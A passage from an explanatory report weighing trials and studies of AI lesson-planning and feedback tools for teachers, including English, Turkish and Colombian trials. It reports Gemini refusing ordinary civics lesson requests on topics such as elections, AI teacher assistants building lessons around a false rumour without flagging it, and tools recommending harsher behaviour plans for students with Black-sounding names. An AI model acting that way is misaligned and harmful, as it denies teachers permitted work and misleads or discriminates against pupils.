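In both trials, teachers who were less confident in their subject knowledge saved more time, as did those who were more confident with technology. In the Aila trial, newer teachers and those less sure of their teaching methods also saved more. These results are less certain than those for the full samples because they rest on fewer teachers, but it is reassuring that the pattern was much the same with different tools and in different kinds of school.

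New teachers probably saved more time because they have to prepare far more from scratch. Experienced teachers have years of lessons to reuse, and the EEF notes that they preferred to modify existing plans. New teachers were also more likely to create lesson plans with Aila, according to Tes' *Oak’s AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026). They may therefore have saved more because they used the tool more, rather than because it saved them more each time.

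The teachers who save the most time are also the least able to spot mistakes. A physics specialist will notice if a worksheet confuses mass with weight, but a biologist teaching the topic for the first time may not. Poet and Aston warn that checking may be a bigger task for teachers who know less about the subject. If such a teacher checks carefully, she loses some of the time she saved. If she doesn't, she records a larger saving, but any mistakes she misses reach her pupils. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from time records alone, so it matters whether the lessons were as good.

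### Did the lessons get worse?

NFER tried to find out. In the ChatGPT trial, it asked every teacher to send in all the materials for three lessons from the second five weeks, and offered schools £30 for each teacher who did so. Roy and colleagues planned to judge them as follows:

1. They would randomly pick 40 lessons, 20 from each group, with no more than one from any school.
2. Five experienced science teachers, who did not know which group a lesson came from, would each review 16 of them. Every lesson would then have two reviewers.
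3. The reviewers would give up to five points each for clarity, for engaging students and checking their understanding, for suitability to the class, and for the quality and accuracy of the science.
4. The panel would meet, discuss the lessons and rank them from 1 to 40.
5. The researchers would then test whether one group's lessons tended to rank higher than the other's.

Roy and colleagues found no evidence that the two groups' lessons differed in quality. The panel was not told which lessons AI had helped to write, so it could not mark them down for that reason. But 40 lessons is a very small sample, and Poet and Aston say that NFER received fewer materials than it had hoped for.

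Even with all 40, the comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations. A drop that large would make the typical lesson in the ChatGPT group worse than about four out of five lessons in the comparison group. If ChatGPT had lowered or raised quality by half a standard deviation, which teachers would surely notice, the researchers would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

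Another weakness is that teachers chose which three lessons to send, and Poet and Aston think they probably sent the ones they were happiest with. The panel was therefore unlikely to see the poor worksheets that teachers used. This could have hidden a decline in quality if AI mainly made the worst lessons worse.

The panel's judgements also provide little evidence about the quality of ChatGPT's own writing, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. Roy and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT would have generated the ChatGPT group's materials, but those teachers used it for only a third of their lessons, and usually for one activity in each. Some of the lessons that the panel judged may have contained nothing from ChatGPT, and most of the rest were probably the teacher's own work with an AI-written quiz or starter activity. The judgements are still relevant to a school deciding whether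 to let its staff use a chatbot, because they concern the work of teachers who had access to one.

In the Aila trial, independent teachers also assessed the quality of the materials. The Education Endowment Foundation reports that those from the Aila group were "no worse" than the others, but its summary omits how many lessons the assessors judged and how large a difference would have counted as worse, so it is hard to know how far to trust the finding. Light use of Aila is an even bigger problem. If teachers in the Aila group planned only 7% of their lessons with the tool, a random sample of 100 of their lessons would include about seven planned with its help. Unless NFER deliberately chose lessons in which teachers had used Aila, even a serious fault in its plans would barely have affected the average.

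Becky Francis, the charity's chief executive, said the two trials had shown that AI can save teachers time "without harming quality", but that is too strong, at least for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT trial makes a large decline in quality unlikely among teachers who use a chatbot for an occasional quiz. It does not rule out a moderate decline, and it cannot show what would happen if teachers had a chatbot do most of their planning.

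### What the trials can say about pupils

Neither trial tested what pupils had learned. Teachers reported how they used the time they saved, but nobody checked whether this helped their pupils, and Roy and colleagues thought a longer trial would be needed to find out. The panel in the ChatGPT trial found no sign of better lessons, although it could easily have missed an improvement.

The closest evidence about pupils comes from their teachers' impressions. In the final survey, 35% of teachers agreed that ChatGPT had helped them engage their pupils, 16% disagreed and about half were neutral. Even if the 35% were right, pupils can be more engaged without learning more. The EEF now has a £2.5 million fund for research on how generative AI affects learning, including what happens when people rely on it to think for them.

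## What reviewers find in AI-written lesson plans

In both English trials, the reviewers judged lessons that probably contained little AI writing, because teachers rarely used the tools. Other researchers have examined plans straight from the tools, before any teacher changed them. These plans tend to be clear and well organised, but most of their activities involve recalling facts or following the teacher's directions.

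It is unclear whether AI-written plans are worse than what teachers would otherwise use. In blind comparisons, experienced educators rated ChatGPT's plans above student teachers' plans but preferred professional designers' plans to GPT-4's.

### How researchers score a plan

Researchers usually send a tool the same kind of request for many topics, then score the plans against a rubric, a list of qualities with a scale for each. Some rubrics are long. In *Elmes* (2026), a set of tests for language models in education, experts gave lesson plans up to five points on each of 15 dimensions, including activity design, assessment and whether a teacher could realistically carry out the plan.

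Those experts did not know which model had written each plan, and the panel in the ChatGPT trial did not know which lessons AI had helped to write. Reviewers may still guess the source, because chatbots' plans follow such a regular format.

Researchers also need to check that scorers agree, and the percentage of matching scores can mislead. Suppose two people sort activities into "recall" and "analysis", and each puts 90% of them under recall. They would agree on 82% of the activities even if they sorted at random, so 85% agreement would mean very little. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for chance agreement. It is zero when people agree no more than they would by chance and one when they agree completely. In this example, 85% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.17.

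### A lot of recall and little analysis

Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, examined 310 AI-written plans for eighth-grade civics lessons in Massachusetts. They asked ten local history teachers how they would request a plan from a chatbot, and most wrote broad requests. So in August 2024 the researchers sent one-line requests to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft Copilot. For each of the state's 53 civics standards, they asked for a lesson plan and then for a "highly interactive" one. Gemini refused requests on some topics, including elections.

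The researchers labelled all 2,230 activities using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills from remembering, understanding and applying up to analysing, evaluating and creating. They put 45% at the lowest level and 90% in the bottom three. Asking for a highly interactive lesson made little difference. In Gemini's plans, 85% of the extension activities were in the top three levels, compared with 9% of the activities meant for class time, so many students might never do the most demanding work.

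They also found no multicultural content in 94% of the activities. Some of these covered topics where it would be hard to include any, but one ChatGPT plan on civil rights related to race, gender and disability left out the Americans with Disabilities Act.

Two of the researchers labelled every plan, the other two checked the labels, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They did not report how often they had agreed before the discussion. They also knew that AI had written all the plans and had no human-written plans for comparison.

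The 90% figure depends heavily on how the researchers classified activities. They counted mock protests and debates with assigned positions as "applying", but another team might have classified a debate as analysis or evaluation. If a third of the "applying" activities were reclassified that way, the share of higher-order activities would rise from 10% to about 18%. That is still low, and nearly half of the activities would still be recall.

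Chen, Cheng and colleagues, in *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, found something similar in other subjects. They scored 90 eighth-grade plans in maths, science and history from GPT-4 and two products built for teachers, MagicSchool and SchoolAI. In most of the plans, the teacher made nearly all the decisions, and the most common kind of classroom talk was repetition of key facts. Plans from the two teacher products had the same problem.

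The same researchers then built their own generator on GPT-4 and included a definition of student agency (students setting goals and making choices about their learning) in its instructions. Its plans scored much higher. This shows that better instructions can change a plan considerably, but the improvement was to be expected because the instructions in effect contained the scoring criteria.

### Errors and bias

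In 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, tested four AI assistants for teachers: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. The makers of these products can change the language model inside them at any time.

*Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants*, a summary from the California School Boards Association, describes one of the worst results. When testers asked about the false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, Khanmigo and MagicSchool both generated suggestions for lessons linking it to poverty and food insecurity, and neither response identified the claim as false. The testers also found that many platforms made it "too easy" to send AI material to a class without reviewing it.

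In another test, reviewers requested behaviour plans for 50 students with white-sounding names and 50 with Black-sounding names. The tools recommended more punitive measures for the students with Black-sounding names, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025). The companies said they could not reproduce the result, according to Privacy International's piece of the same title.

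If the result is right, telling teachers to check everything will not solve the problem, because the bias shows up only across many plans and a teacher who asks for a plan for one student has nothing to compare it with. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises against using AI for behaviour plans at all.

The organisation's newer review of Google's school version of Gemini, *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), found subtler faults in lesson materials. For example, a lesson on the California missions mostly took the Spanish point of view. But the reviewers found Gemini generally accurate on well-established content such as basic science and mathematics. Tests like these show that a tool can fail in a particular way, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, where few teachers will ask for a lesson about a rumour that immigrants eat pets.

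### One lesson before and after a teacher's revision

In this invented example, a teacher asks a chatbot to write a science lesson for ten-year-olds with the objective "explain what happens to sugar when it dissolves in water", then revises the draft.

| Part of the lesson | Generic AI plan | Teacher's revision |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ask pupils what they know about dissolving | Put a cup of water on a scale, which reads 200 g. Pupils write down what it will read after 10 g of sugar has dissolved in the water |
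| Explanation | Define "dissolve", "soluble" and "solution" | Stir in the sugar and read the scale. Ask where the extra 10 g comes from if nobody can see the sugar |
| Activity | In groups, stir sugar, salt and sand into water and record which dissolve | Keep this activity |
| End | Pupils write three things they have learned | Ask whether the salt in a bowl of soup is still there, and how they could tell |
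| Adaptation | "Provide extra support where needed" | Demonstrate the weighing, because the school has only one accurate scale. Give four pupils who are new to English picture cards for "dissolve" and "melt" |

The likely misconception is that sugar disappears when it dissolves. With the original plan, a pupil who believed this could correctly record that sugar dissolves and sand doesn't without changing their mind. With the revised plan, that pupil would probably write "200 g" in the first five minutes. If half the class did the same, the teacher would know to spend longer on the explanation. The four pupils who are new to English can answer too, because they only need to write a number.

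A chatbot could have suggested the misconception and the weighing question if the teacher had asked, and Aila's template already has a section for misconceptions. But the chatbot could have accounted for the school's only scale and the four pupils only if she had mentioned them.

### Drafts, newer models and the alternatives

Judging AI by unedited plans is a little unfair, because teachers don't have to use a chatbot's first answer. Trust and Maloy themselves see chatbots as a useful source of ideas. They told Education Week (2025) that a teacher could ask for ten ways to teach a topic, or give the chatbot her own plan and ask for 15 ways to improve it.

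How much this helps depends on whether teachers revise. Many teachers in the Aila trial adapted what they downloaded. But only two of the ten history teachers in Massachusetts said they would ask a chatbot to revise its first plan, and teachers in the Turkish trial revised very little.

The models have also improved much since the civics study, and newer ones probably write better plans, but the direct evidence is poor. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (Liu, 2025) analysed 15 physics plans attributed to newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the learning objectives still clustered at the two lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy. However, all 15 plans covered the same topic, and software scored them. Liu also dates the plans to June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, so either the date or the model name must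 be wrong. Repeating the civics study with the same requests and current models would be more useful.

The most important objection is that these studies do not compare AI plans with what teachers would otherwise use, which for a new teacher may be a plan of her own. In *Bots and Beginners*, Kessner and Kaka (2025) asked ten experts who train social studies teachers to rate six high-school plans without knowing who had written them. Student teachers had written three of the plans and ChatGPT the other three (*Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?*). The experts rated ChatGPT's plans higher for clarity, for matching the assessment to the objectives and even for including inquiry. The student teachers' plans were less consistent but sometimes had more historical depth.

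This is consistent with the civics study, because AI plans can have too little analysis and still have more than a beginner's plans. But six plans is a tiny sample, and one weak student teacher could have made a large difference. Having ten raters makes the scores for those six plans more reliable but doesn't show much about other plans.

AI did less well when compared with professional work. Sarkar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Feedback to Choice*, showed 16 experienced maths educators pairs of lesson plans without saying who or what had written them. In 206 pairs, one plan was by a professional designer and the other by GPT-4, which the researchers had given detailed instructions. The educators chose the professional's plan 59% of the time. If each pair is treated as an independent judgement, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the preference is probably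 real but not overwhelming.

The educators also compared the designers' plans with those of LLaMA-2-13b, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on lesson plans by experts. They chose the designers' plans only 54% of the time, less often than against GPT-4, which is odd because they preferred GPT-4 to LLaMA when they compared the two directly. This may be partly because a higher proportion of the GPT-4 comparisons involved elementary lessons, where educators particularly liked the human plans. The exact percentages are only a rough guide.

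Many teachers use downloaded materials rather than their own plans or a professional designer's. Trust and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of history teachers used materials from TPT, an online marketplace. They also cite several studies that judged TPT's materials to be of low or moderate quality. An AI-written plan that mostly asks students to recall facts may replace a download with the same weakness.

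AI-written lessons pose a greater risk to schools with a carefully sequenced curriculum. Common Sense Media warns that these lessons can disrupt the order in which students are meant to learn material, and advises teachers to give the tool their existing materials and ask it to adapt them. A reviewer who reads one plan at a time would miss this problem, because each plan may be good by itself.

The Aila trial made the most realistic comparison, because teachers in the comparison group could use any AI tool except Aila. Schools Week reported that the panel would not know whether AI had helped with a lesson. Hills and Henkel (2026) reported "no difference" in quality in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, a podcast episode on the education website BOLD. But teachers used Aila too rarely for this result to show much about the plans it writes.

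### Why a good plan may not lead to a good lesson

Reviewers who score a lesson plan with a rubric are judging a document, and the lesson itself may go better or worse than the plan suggests. The teacher may explain the idea badly, run out of time or fail to notice that half the class is lost, and a skilled teacher can make a dull plan work. Gettysburg Connection headlined its article about the civics study *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*. That goes too far, because no students took part in the study, so nobody could have observed whether the plans inspired them.

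Every rubric also reflects a view of good teaching. Chen and colleagues gave low scores to plans in which the teacher controlled most of the activities. Someone who thinks students learn a new topic best from clear explanation and plenty of practice might have given the same plans high scores. Researchers have to measure what students learn to find out which view is right.

In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 51 expert tutors compared plans that AI models had written for students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. In a separate experiment, students took a test, spent an hour with one of the AI tutors and took another test without help.

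The experts especially liked plans from Anthropic's Opus models. Yet students taught by one of these, Opus 5, improved by 12.6 percentage points, compared with 13.1 for students taught by Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest model in the study, and 7.8 for students who had no tutoring. The small gap between the two models could easily be due to chance, but the experts' preferences did not reliably predict which tutor would teach best. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that some poorly rated models compensated by replying quickly, which encouraged students to practise more.

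These were adults working alone with a chatbot, and their gains came from the whole session rather than the plan. Having teachers use AI plans with real classes is a closer test for schools. Liu describes a small study by Karaman and Göksu in which ChatGPT planned five weeks of maths lessons for 24 third-grade students, and teachers planned the lessons for 15 others. Average scores rose by 23 points in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the other, and their final scores did not differ significantly.

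Liu concludes that the AI plans were "at least as effective" as the teachers' plans, but the study was far too small to show that. With 39 children, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was around 0.9 standard deviations or larger, which would be enormous for five weeks of lessons. The ChatGPT plans could have been considerably worse or better, and the study could still have missed the difference.

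## A trial that followed the students of teachers given AI

Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, tested how giving teachers an AI tool affects their students. Their trial, released in June 2026, followed 2,816 middle and high school students in a chain of private schools in Türkiye. Students whose teachers had the tool found their courses slightly less enjoyable, interesting and important than other students did. The two groups' exam scores were about the same on average, but among students whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial, those whose teachers had the tool scored lower.

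It is the only trial of a lesson-preparation tool in the Stanford review that tested students, so a lot rests on its results.

### Who got the tool

The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025, according to Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. The analysis covered 193 teachers in 14 schools. publicanpolicy explains that the researchers randomly assigned 85 subject departments to three groups:

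- Teachers in the comparison group carried on as usual and could use any other AI tool.
- A second group received the researchers' AI tool.
- A third group received the tool and weekly emails that showed how much they had used it and encouraged them to continue.

The researchers assigned whole departments to have the tool or not, because colleagues share materials. A student could therefore have a maths teacher with the tool and a history teacher without it. In *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner counts more than 14,000 records in the analysis. Each record covers one student in one course, and there are about five per student.

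The tool ran on GPT-4o, the model that Aila used in late 2024, and drew on materials from Türkiye's official curriculum. It had presets for planning lessons, writing homework and exams, addressing misconceptions, adapting work for different students, giving feedback and writing administrative messages. Teachers received an hour of training.

The comparison teachers could use ChatGPT or anything else, so the trial did not compare teaching with AI to teaching without it. Sungu thinks the results may understate the risks of relying on AI, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, a reprint of Barshay's column. That follows only if most uses of AI do some harm. If the comparison teachers used other AI tools well and this tool was a poor one, the trial would overstate the harm from AI in general.

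Edutopia's *With AI Lessons, Students Sense Your Absence* describes the trial as much larger, with more than 500 teachers, about 14,000 students and 24 schools. The 14,000 is probably the number of records, mistaken for the number of students. The teacher and school figures may cover everyone who enrolled. If so, more than half the teachers dropped out before the analysis, which would weaken the trial, especially if different kinds of teachers left each group.

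### Lower motivation and similar exam scores

Intrinsic motivation was 0.11 SD lower among students whose teachers had the tool than among students whose teachers did not. A difference of that size would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 46th from the bottom.

That effect is small, and the estimate is imprecise. The abstract gives no margin of error, but if the difference only just reached statistical significance at the usual 5% level, the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.22 SD. The trial was less precise than its large number of students suggests, because the researchers randomised only 85 departments and students with the same teacher tend to have similar opinions of the course.

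The researchers measured motivation only at the end of the trial, when it was lower among the students of teachers given AI than in the comparison group. They did not track whether it fell over time, although FutureEd wrote in its headline that engagement "drops". Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but measuring motivation at the start as well would have made the estimate more precise and shown whether the groups began at similar levels.

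Students' confidence was also lower on average, but Kirschner notes that this result was less certain statistically.

The researchers used externally administered exams, so teachers with the tool could not have marked more strictly or generously than the others. They also accounted for students' earlier performance. The tool had no statistically significant effect on average scores.

De Bruyckere (2026) points out in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?* that scores were very high in both groups, which makes this result less reassuring than it sounds. When many students are close to full marks, an exam has a ceiling effect, meaning it can't distinguish a student who knows just enough to answer everything from one who knows much more. The second student could learn somewhat less than usual and still get the same mark. The tool could also have helped strong students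 without raising their scores.

### Which teachers counted as lower-performing

The researchers classed teachers by comparing their students' marks before the trial with those of other teachers' students in the same department. Among students of the lower-performing teachers, exam scores were 0.129 SD lower and confidence was 0.183 SD lower when the teacher was given the tool. Both differences were statistically significant. Students of the other teachers did no worse when the teacher was given the tool, and Kirschner says they may have done slightly better.

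The method of classing teachers is crude. With 193 teachers in 85 departments, the average department had only two or three teachers in the analysis. If a school has two maths teachers whose students average 78 and 81, the first would count as lower-performing, even though the gap could be due to chance or to her teaching students who find maths harder. Some teachers in this trial may have been classed as weaker because their students were already struggling, in which case the finding would partly be about how AI-written materials affect those students.

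The contrast between the two kinds of teacher is also less certain than it looks. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not prove that the effects differ, because the difference could be due to chance. The ceiling effect was probably strongest where scores were highest. If students of the higher-performing teachers were already close to full marks, the exam could have missed some harm to them. The harm would then look more concentrated among the other students than it was.

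However, Fesler and colleagues found that less experienced and lower-rated tutors tended to benefit most in trials of AI support for tutors, such as Tutor CoPilot.

If the Turkish pattern is real, a school could see its largest time savings and its largest learning losses in the same classrooms. In both English trials, teachers who were less confident in their subject saved the most time. They are not necessarily the teachers whose students get low marks, but the two groups probably overlap. The Turkish trial can't show whether the savings and losses occur together, because its outcomes, as publicanpolicy lists them, did not include teachers' time. The claim in Barshay's title that teachers save time has to rest on other research.

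### What teachers asked for and what they came to think

In the tool's logs, 66% of teachers' conversations were requests for things like lecture notes, homework, exams, syllabuses and reports. Only 16% concerned misconceptions, feedback, adapting work for particular students or similar support, even though the tool had presets for these jobs.

Half of the conversations contained no more than two messages from the teacher. Sungu and colleagues concluded that teachers "typically accepted AI-generated outputs with minimal iteration", in a passage that Kirschner quotes. But the logs don't record what teachers did with the text after copying it elsewhere. A teacher might ask for ten questions, paste them into a document, delete four and rewrite two, and the log would contain only her one message. publicanpolicy makes the same point but still thinks the short conversations suggest that teachers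 were getting tasks done rather than thinking about teaching.

Interviews with other teachers suggest that they do a lot of revision outside their conversations with AI. EducationHQ's *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material* reports on interviews with 57 teachers in Australia and Sweden who had used AI for their work. Many described constantly checking and reworking its output, and sometimes rejecting it. People in interviews may exaggerate how careful they are, and these teachers worked in different countries and with different tools from those in the trial. Still, short conversations with AI are weak evidence of careless use.

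The researchers also asked teachers whether they thought AI helped or harmed students' learning. On average, their views did not change during the trial, but teachers who had used AI heavily beforehand became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that people are at first impressed by a program that answers any request instantly, and notice its drawbacks only later. De Bruyckere, who writes about education research, recognised this from his own experience.

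Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. People whose first answer is unusually favourable or critical tend to give a more ordinary one the second time. If the heavy users began with the higher opinion of AI, the two groups' opinions would move closer together even if they had learned nothing from the tool. Comparing them with similar teachers who did not get the tool would distinguish between the two explanations.

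Teachers' opinions are not a good guide to whether the tool harmed motivation, because a difference of 0.11 SD is too small for a teacher to notice in her own class.

### Why students may have been less motivated

Barshay reports that the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the AI-written materials teachers used, so they can only suggest why students were less motivated.

Sungu thinks teachers may have used AI as a "crutch", delegating work they would have done better themselves. He compares them to students who use AI to get answers, as in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, an earlier trial he worked on. The logs fit this idea, since most teachers' requests were for finished materials. But nobody knows whether those materials were worse than the ones they replaced. A teacher without the tool may have taken a worksheet from a textbook, a colleague or ChatGPT,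 none of which would have required much more thought.

De Bruyckere describes a version of this explanation in which the materials may be good. If AI chooses the examples and anticipates the mistakes for a teacher, she will be less ready when a student asks why dividing by a fraction makes a number bigger, and only someone observing the lesson would notice.

The researchers also suggest that students lose their teacher's own voice, including the humour, stories and favourite examples. Sungu told Barshay that AI-written material may be technically good, but that when everything is uniform, "it just becomes a bit more boring". This explanation fits the overall results better than delegation does, because duller lessons could lower students' enjoyment without lowering their exam scores. It does not explain why scores were lower among students of the lower-performing teachers.

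The researchers could also test the voice explanation. They assigned departments separately, so some students probably had teachers with the tool in most of their courses and others in only one or two. If sameness is the problem, students with more AI-assisted courses should find each of those courses duller.

The difference in motivation was larger among students of teachers who had used AI heavily before the trial. Edutopia quotes the researchers as saying that motivation "scales with the intensity of their teachers' AI use". But teachers were not randomly assigned to be heavy users, and those who were may have differed from the others in ways that affected how students responded to the tool. The result is also puzzling because heavy users in the comparison group could keep using other AI tools, so getting one more should have made the least difference to teachers like them. Heavy users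 may have taken up the new tool more eagerly, or it may have replaced something that had worked better.

The weekly reminders offer a better test because they were randomly assigned to departments. If the reminders led teachers to use the tool more, and more use harms students' motivation, then students whose teachers got reminders should have been less motivated than students whose teachers had only the tool.

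Sungu suspects that the exam scores were lower because weaker teachers use AI's output as it is, while stronger ones treat it as a first draft. When he uses AI to create games and polls for his own university classes, they look great at first, but then he finds that the examples and numbers don't make sense. He told Barshay that he spends as long improving them as he would have saved.

His suspicion is reasonable, since a teacher has to know a subject well to see what is wrong with a worksheet. To test it, the researchers would need to compare the tool's output with what each teacher handed out, but the logs contain only the output. Kirschner treats the idea as closer to a finding when he writes that weaker teachers "seemed to be more likely" to let the tool do their thinking.

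Teachers with the tool may also have set more work, since an exercise sheet took only seconds to produce. Few students enjoy extra homework, so this would explain lower motivation even if the quality of the materials did not fall. This is a guess, but counting the assignments in each group would test it.

### Whether students need to know that AI was used

Nobody told the students in this trial that their teachers had an AI tool, although the headline of Meltzer's article implies otherwise. The trial also doesn't show that students "intuit" the difference between an AI-written lesson and a teacher's own and so don't need to be told, which Edutopia comes close to claiming. Students rated their courses, and they could have found a lesson dull without knowing why.

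Other research suggests that students can be worse off with AI-written feedback even when they don't know AI wrote it. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, cite a study by Er and colleagues of a Java programming course. Students who received comments from instructors improved their assignments more than those who received comments from GPT-4, and found the comments more useful. Neither group knew who or what had written the comments, so the difference must have come from the comments themselves.

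But Vu and colleagues also cite research in which people found a message less supportive when they suspected AI had been involved, even if nobody had raised the possibility. Some of the Turkish students may have recognised ChatGPT's style, particularly if they used the tool for their own homework.

The most direct test of what people believe about AI-written comments is an experiment by Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*. They recruited 150 adults online for an hour-long tutorial on making pictures with code, and analysed the results of the 148 who submitted any. At four points, participants submitted their code and received comments on it. Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote all the comments from the same set of instructions. The wording varied because each person had written different code, but the only planned differences were the label and the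 delay:

- 49 people got comments after five seconds, labelled as written by AI.
- 49 people got comments after a minute, with the same label.
- 50 people got comments after a minute, labelled as written by a human teaching assistant.

The delay matters because people expect a human to take longer than a computer. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether people were responding to the label or to the wait. People who waited a minute for AI comments wrote more complex programs than those who got them almost immediately, perhaps because the pause gave them time to think.

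Almost half of the people who saw the human label (23 of 50) did not believe it. Morris and Maes had planned to leave them out of the main analysis, so they compared the other 27, who believed the label or were unsure about it, with the people who had waited a minute for AI comments. The 27 spent nearly 16 minutes on each part of the tutorial, about 28% longer than the AI group, which spent just over 12. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing five measures. The two groups rated the comments as about equally helpful.

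The 23 who did not believe the label spent less time on the task and wrote shorter, simpler programs than people who knew their comments came from AI. About a quarter of the 23 said they had skimmed the comments, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups.

These results suggest that believing in a human reader may help and that recognizing a false label may do harm. But Morris and Maes randomized only the labels, not whether people believed them. They asked about belief at the end of the tutorial, when people who had enjoyed it may have been more willing to think a real person had helped them. Those who believed the label and those who didn't were similar in age, coding experience and prior attitudes to AI, which is somewhat reassuring, but the groups were small.

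An intention-to-treat comparison avoids this problem by counting everyone given the human label, whether or not they believed it. Compared with people who waited a minute for AI comments, those who believed the label spent 0.61 SD more time on the task and those who didn't spent 0.70 SD less. Weighted by group size, these differences almost exactly cancel out, so labeling AI-written comments as human had roughly no effect on how long people worked.

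In their own experiment, Vu and colleagues told 27 computer science students that one of their two online tutors was human and the other was an AI, when the same person was behind both. The students gave the supposed human somewhat higher typical ratings for enjoyment and personal connection, but no difference was statistically significant after correction. In interviews, many doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its praise artificial. Others felt more anxious with the supposed human because they did not want to make mistakes or ask too many questions.

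The participants were adults and university students receiving comments or tutoring, often from strangers. School students who see their teacher every day may react differently to a worksheet. Even so, neither experiment supports keeping AI use secret. Secrecy would not improve a poor worksheet, and students who find out may trust their teacher less. Morris and Maes suggest that openly labelling AI feedback is safer when students would not believe that a human wrote it.

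### How far the Turkish results apply

The trial covered one semester, one tool and one chain of private schools. Teachers and students in Turkish state schools or in other countries may be quite different. Ten weeks is too short to show whether students get used to AI-written materials, or whether their motivation keeps falling and eventually affects their marks.

GPT-4o is also well behind current models. How much this matters depends on why students were less motivated. A newer model would help if the cause was errors or badly chosen examples, but it might not help if students missed their teacher's own stories. Teachers may also be even less inclined to change a more polished draft.

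Kirschner, an educational psychologist, draws a much stronger conclusion. He argues that choosing examples, anticipating misconceptions and deciding what comes next are central to teaching, so a tool that saves time by removing this work is "educationally expensive". He accepts AI for low-stakes administration, finding resources and testing a teacher's ideas. But he calls the spread of generative AI in classrooms a morally unacceptable experiment on children, and says the risks are greatest for the students least able to bear them.

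The trial does not provide enough evidence for Kirschner's argument about disadvantaged students. He acknowledges that the researchers did not measure family income. He reasons that the harm fell on students of less effective teachers, and that low-achieving students and those from poorer neighbourhoods are more likely to have such teachers. His source for the claim about low achievers is a 2003 conference presentation. The evidence that the harm fell mainly on students of less effective teachers is uncertain, and it comes from fee-paying schools.

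He has a stronger case when he complains that people promote AI without evidence and then blame poor implementation when a trial finds harm. Schools should expect companies to show that their tools help students. But claims of harm need evidence too, and a difference of 0.11 SD in one school chain is not enough to condemn all use of AI for planning. Sungu himself warned Barshay against reading the trial as proof that AI is bound to damage education. He thinks it shows that giving teachers access to AI is not enough to improve teaching.

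A trial in Colombia gives a reason to take that distinction seriously. In *Complementing Teachers* (2026), Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales are studying ShaIA, an AI tool that helps maths teachers plan lessons for classes with a wide range of needs. A teacher first describes her class, including whether it has recent migrants or students with disabilities. She then chooses the 10 to 15 factors that matter most for her students and a strategy for each. The tool builds these choices into the plan, so she has to think about her students before she gets a worksheet.

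Teachers in Bogotá also had much more training than those in Türkiye, who had an hour. The Bogotá programme included an introductory session, three workshops, four school visits and three webinars.

In November 2025, about three months after the trial began, students in schools with the tool answered 34.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 31.6% in the other schools, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?*. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales put the gain at about 0.2 standard deviations in their preferred analysis. The average student got only about a third of the questions right, so these tests had no ceiling problem.

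In other ways, the Colombian evidence is weaker than the Turkish evidence. The researchers randomised 158 schools, but some of those assigned to the tool declined it, and some comparison schools received it in their place. The November tests covered only 29 schools, which the researchers chose based on what they could schedule in a short period before the end of the school year. A second analysis, which compared schools only with others in the same small group of similar schools, gave a gain of about 0.4 SD. But it used just eight schools, and the original random assignment remained intact for only two of them. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales describe the results as preliminary.

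The two trials do not contradict each other. The Colombian researchers tested mathematics and did not report on motivation, so their students could have learned more while enjoying their lessons less. Their trial also cannot show whether the AI or the training produced the gain, because teachers received both. A programme of workshops and school visits on adapting lessons to different students might have raised scores without AI.

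## Trials of AI help with feedback, tutoring and progress reports

The Turkish teachers mostly asked for finished materials. Trials of tools that do narrower jobs have had more encouraging results. University teaching assistants who saw AI suggestions gave more feedback, and their students wrote better second drafts. Children whose online tutors had an AI tool passed more of their end-of-lesson quizzes. But in both trials, scores on a separate test did not rise significantly.

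### How AI-assisted feedback works

FeedbackWriter is a tool for marking essays in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, describe how it works:

1. The instructor supplies a rubric with dozens of items, such as explaining that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax.
2. A student submits a draft. For each item, a language model (GPT-4o) picks out the sentences that deal with it.
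3. The model decides whether the draft meets the item.
4. It writes a comment, which is praise if the draft meets the item and otherwise a question or hint that doesn't give away the answer.
5. The teaching assistant sees the essay, the model's decision and its comment, next to a comment that the instructor supplied from earlier semesters. She can reverse the decision, use either comment, edit it, ask for another or write her own.
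6. The student receives only what the assistant has put in the comment boxes, which start empty.

One student called almond milk and oat milk "substitutes", when the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI's comment asked how the two products were related, but a student might learn nothing from that question if she thought she had already answered it. The assistant kept the comment and added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

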